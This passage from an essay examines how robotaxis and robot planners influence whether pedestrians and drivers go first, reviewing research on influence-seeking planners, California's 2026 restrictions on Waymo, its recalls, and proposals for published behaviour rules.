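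The argument is weaker at a crosswalk. In the model, two drivers have equal claims to the road, but a pedestrian in a crosswalk already has the right to go first. Constant caution also isn't always riskier. In two of the four types of encounter that Zhang and colleagues study, it leads to the lowest risk of any combination, because one side going first is safer there than both slowing down.

Sagheb and colleagues designed their planners to keep influencing people as those people learn. The full version tracks the person's current strategy and how it changes with experience, neither of which it can observe directly. It then chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. This calculation is often too slow for real use, so Sagheb and colleagues also built a simpler version that looks one step ahead and is rewarded for keeping the person unsure of the robot's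 goal.

The researchers tested the simpler version on the drone that crossed people's path. The modified drone switched unpredictably between backing off early and backing off only when someone came very close. Each of the 11 participants met this drone 25 times and the original 25 times. The modified drone spent significantly less time reversing, and the researchers report that it consistently got people to "yield the right-of-way". Their statistical test counts repeated crossings by the same few people as independent evidence, so it overstates how certain the result is.

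In the driving experiment with 20 people, only the full planner kept its influence. It also had fewer collisions than the other two planners at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the planner with random noise. Drivers found the full planner harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. Gaining influence this way is awkward near a crosswalk, where pedestrians need to know what a car will do.

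Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots will influence people whether or not anyone plans it. Drivers may become more aggressive around a car that repeatedly merges in front of them or one that always yields, so the researchers think designers should model and control these long-term effects. They add that influence can make driving safer, for example by getting a speeding driver to slow down. These are reasonable grounds for studying planners that influence people, but the cars in their driving experiments earned reward for holding people back, and the same planner could speed up the drift if a company rewarded it for shorter trips.

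The car could also slow the drift if its reward depended partly on whether hesitant pedestrians got across. It might learn to brake early and visibly for them, so that over several encounters they became more willing to cross. No one seems to have tested this.

Milder penalties carry less risk than unpredictable driving. In Cooper and colleagues' bridge game, many of the people who bullied the car stopped after it briefly blocked their way. Such a delay is much easier to defend than the small risk of a crash that makes the threat in Sequential Chicken credible. A regulator could allow these penalties against a driver who forces his way in, or someone who stands in front of a robotaxi for fun, but forbid them against anyone with the right of way. Penalizing the right person on a busy street would still be hard.

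### California's measures in 2026

Since July 2026, companies with driverless cars in California have had to report to the DMV when police issue a notice that one of the cars broke a traffic law. A failure to yield to a pedestrian can therefore count against the company. But if a pedestrian stays on the curb because she expects the car to keep going, an officer watching may see no violation.

The DMV can also restrict a company's permits, and in November it did so quickly. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo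 suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them the same day. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV's restrictions apply to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. They will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

The ban protects construction workers on foot, whose presence the DMV cited. It doesn't change who goes first at a crosswalk, because rides on city streets continued, as Dnistran notes in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Pedestrians could even meet more robotaxis if trips that would have used a freeway now go through neighbourhoods.

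Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened in 11 incidents since the start of October. Waymo is still working on a lasting fix.

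The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, so no car had to leave the road. The update helps people on foot who have the authority to direct traffic. The recall also shows that a regulator can treat a failure to follow a person's signals as a safety defect, which might be a useful precedent for pedestrians, although they have no uniform and usually make no formal signal. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, sees the recall as part of a wider difficulty, because driving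 is a social activity in which people wave each other on and read each other's faces.

School buses are a closer parallel, because drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights whether or not they expect a child to step out. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing such buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Even a clear rule that doesn't depend on forecasts therefore needs road testing after the company installs it.

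California acted within a week on the freeway incidents because they were visible, and video of one had spread widely. If people slowly came to wait more, there would be no such video. To catch this drift, a regulator would need records of who goes first, which companies don't yet have to supply. It would also need to set in advance how large a drop in the share of times people go first should trigger a review.

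It would also help pedestrians to know how robotaxis will behave. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how robotaxis behave around pedestrians, cyclists, school buses and police. For crosswalks, the contract could specify whether the car yields to everyone or only to people it expects to walk, and how sure it must be that someone will wait before it drives on. Tsipursky also wants the federal performance standards that NHTSA is developing to test unusual situations as well as ordinary driving.

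A company might object that publishing this would invite people to step out in front of its cars. But at a crosswalk, people have a legal right to step out when the cars are a safe distance away. A pedestrian who knew that the cars would stop for her could also use that right without first having to step in front of one to find out.
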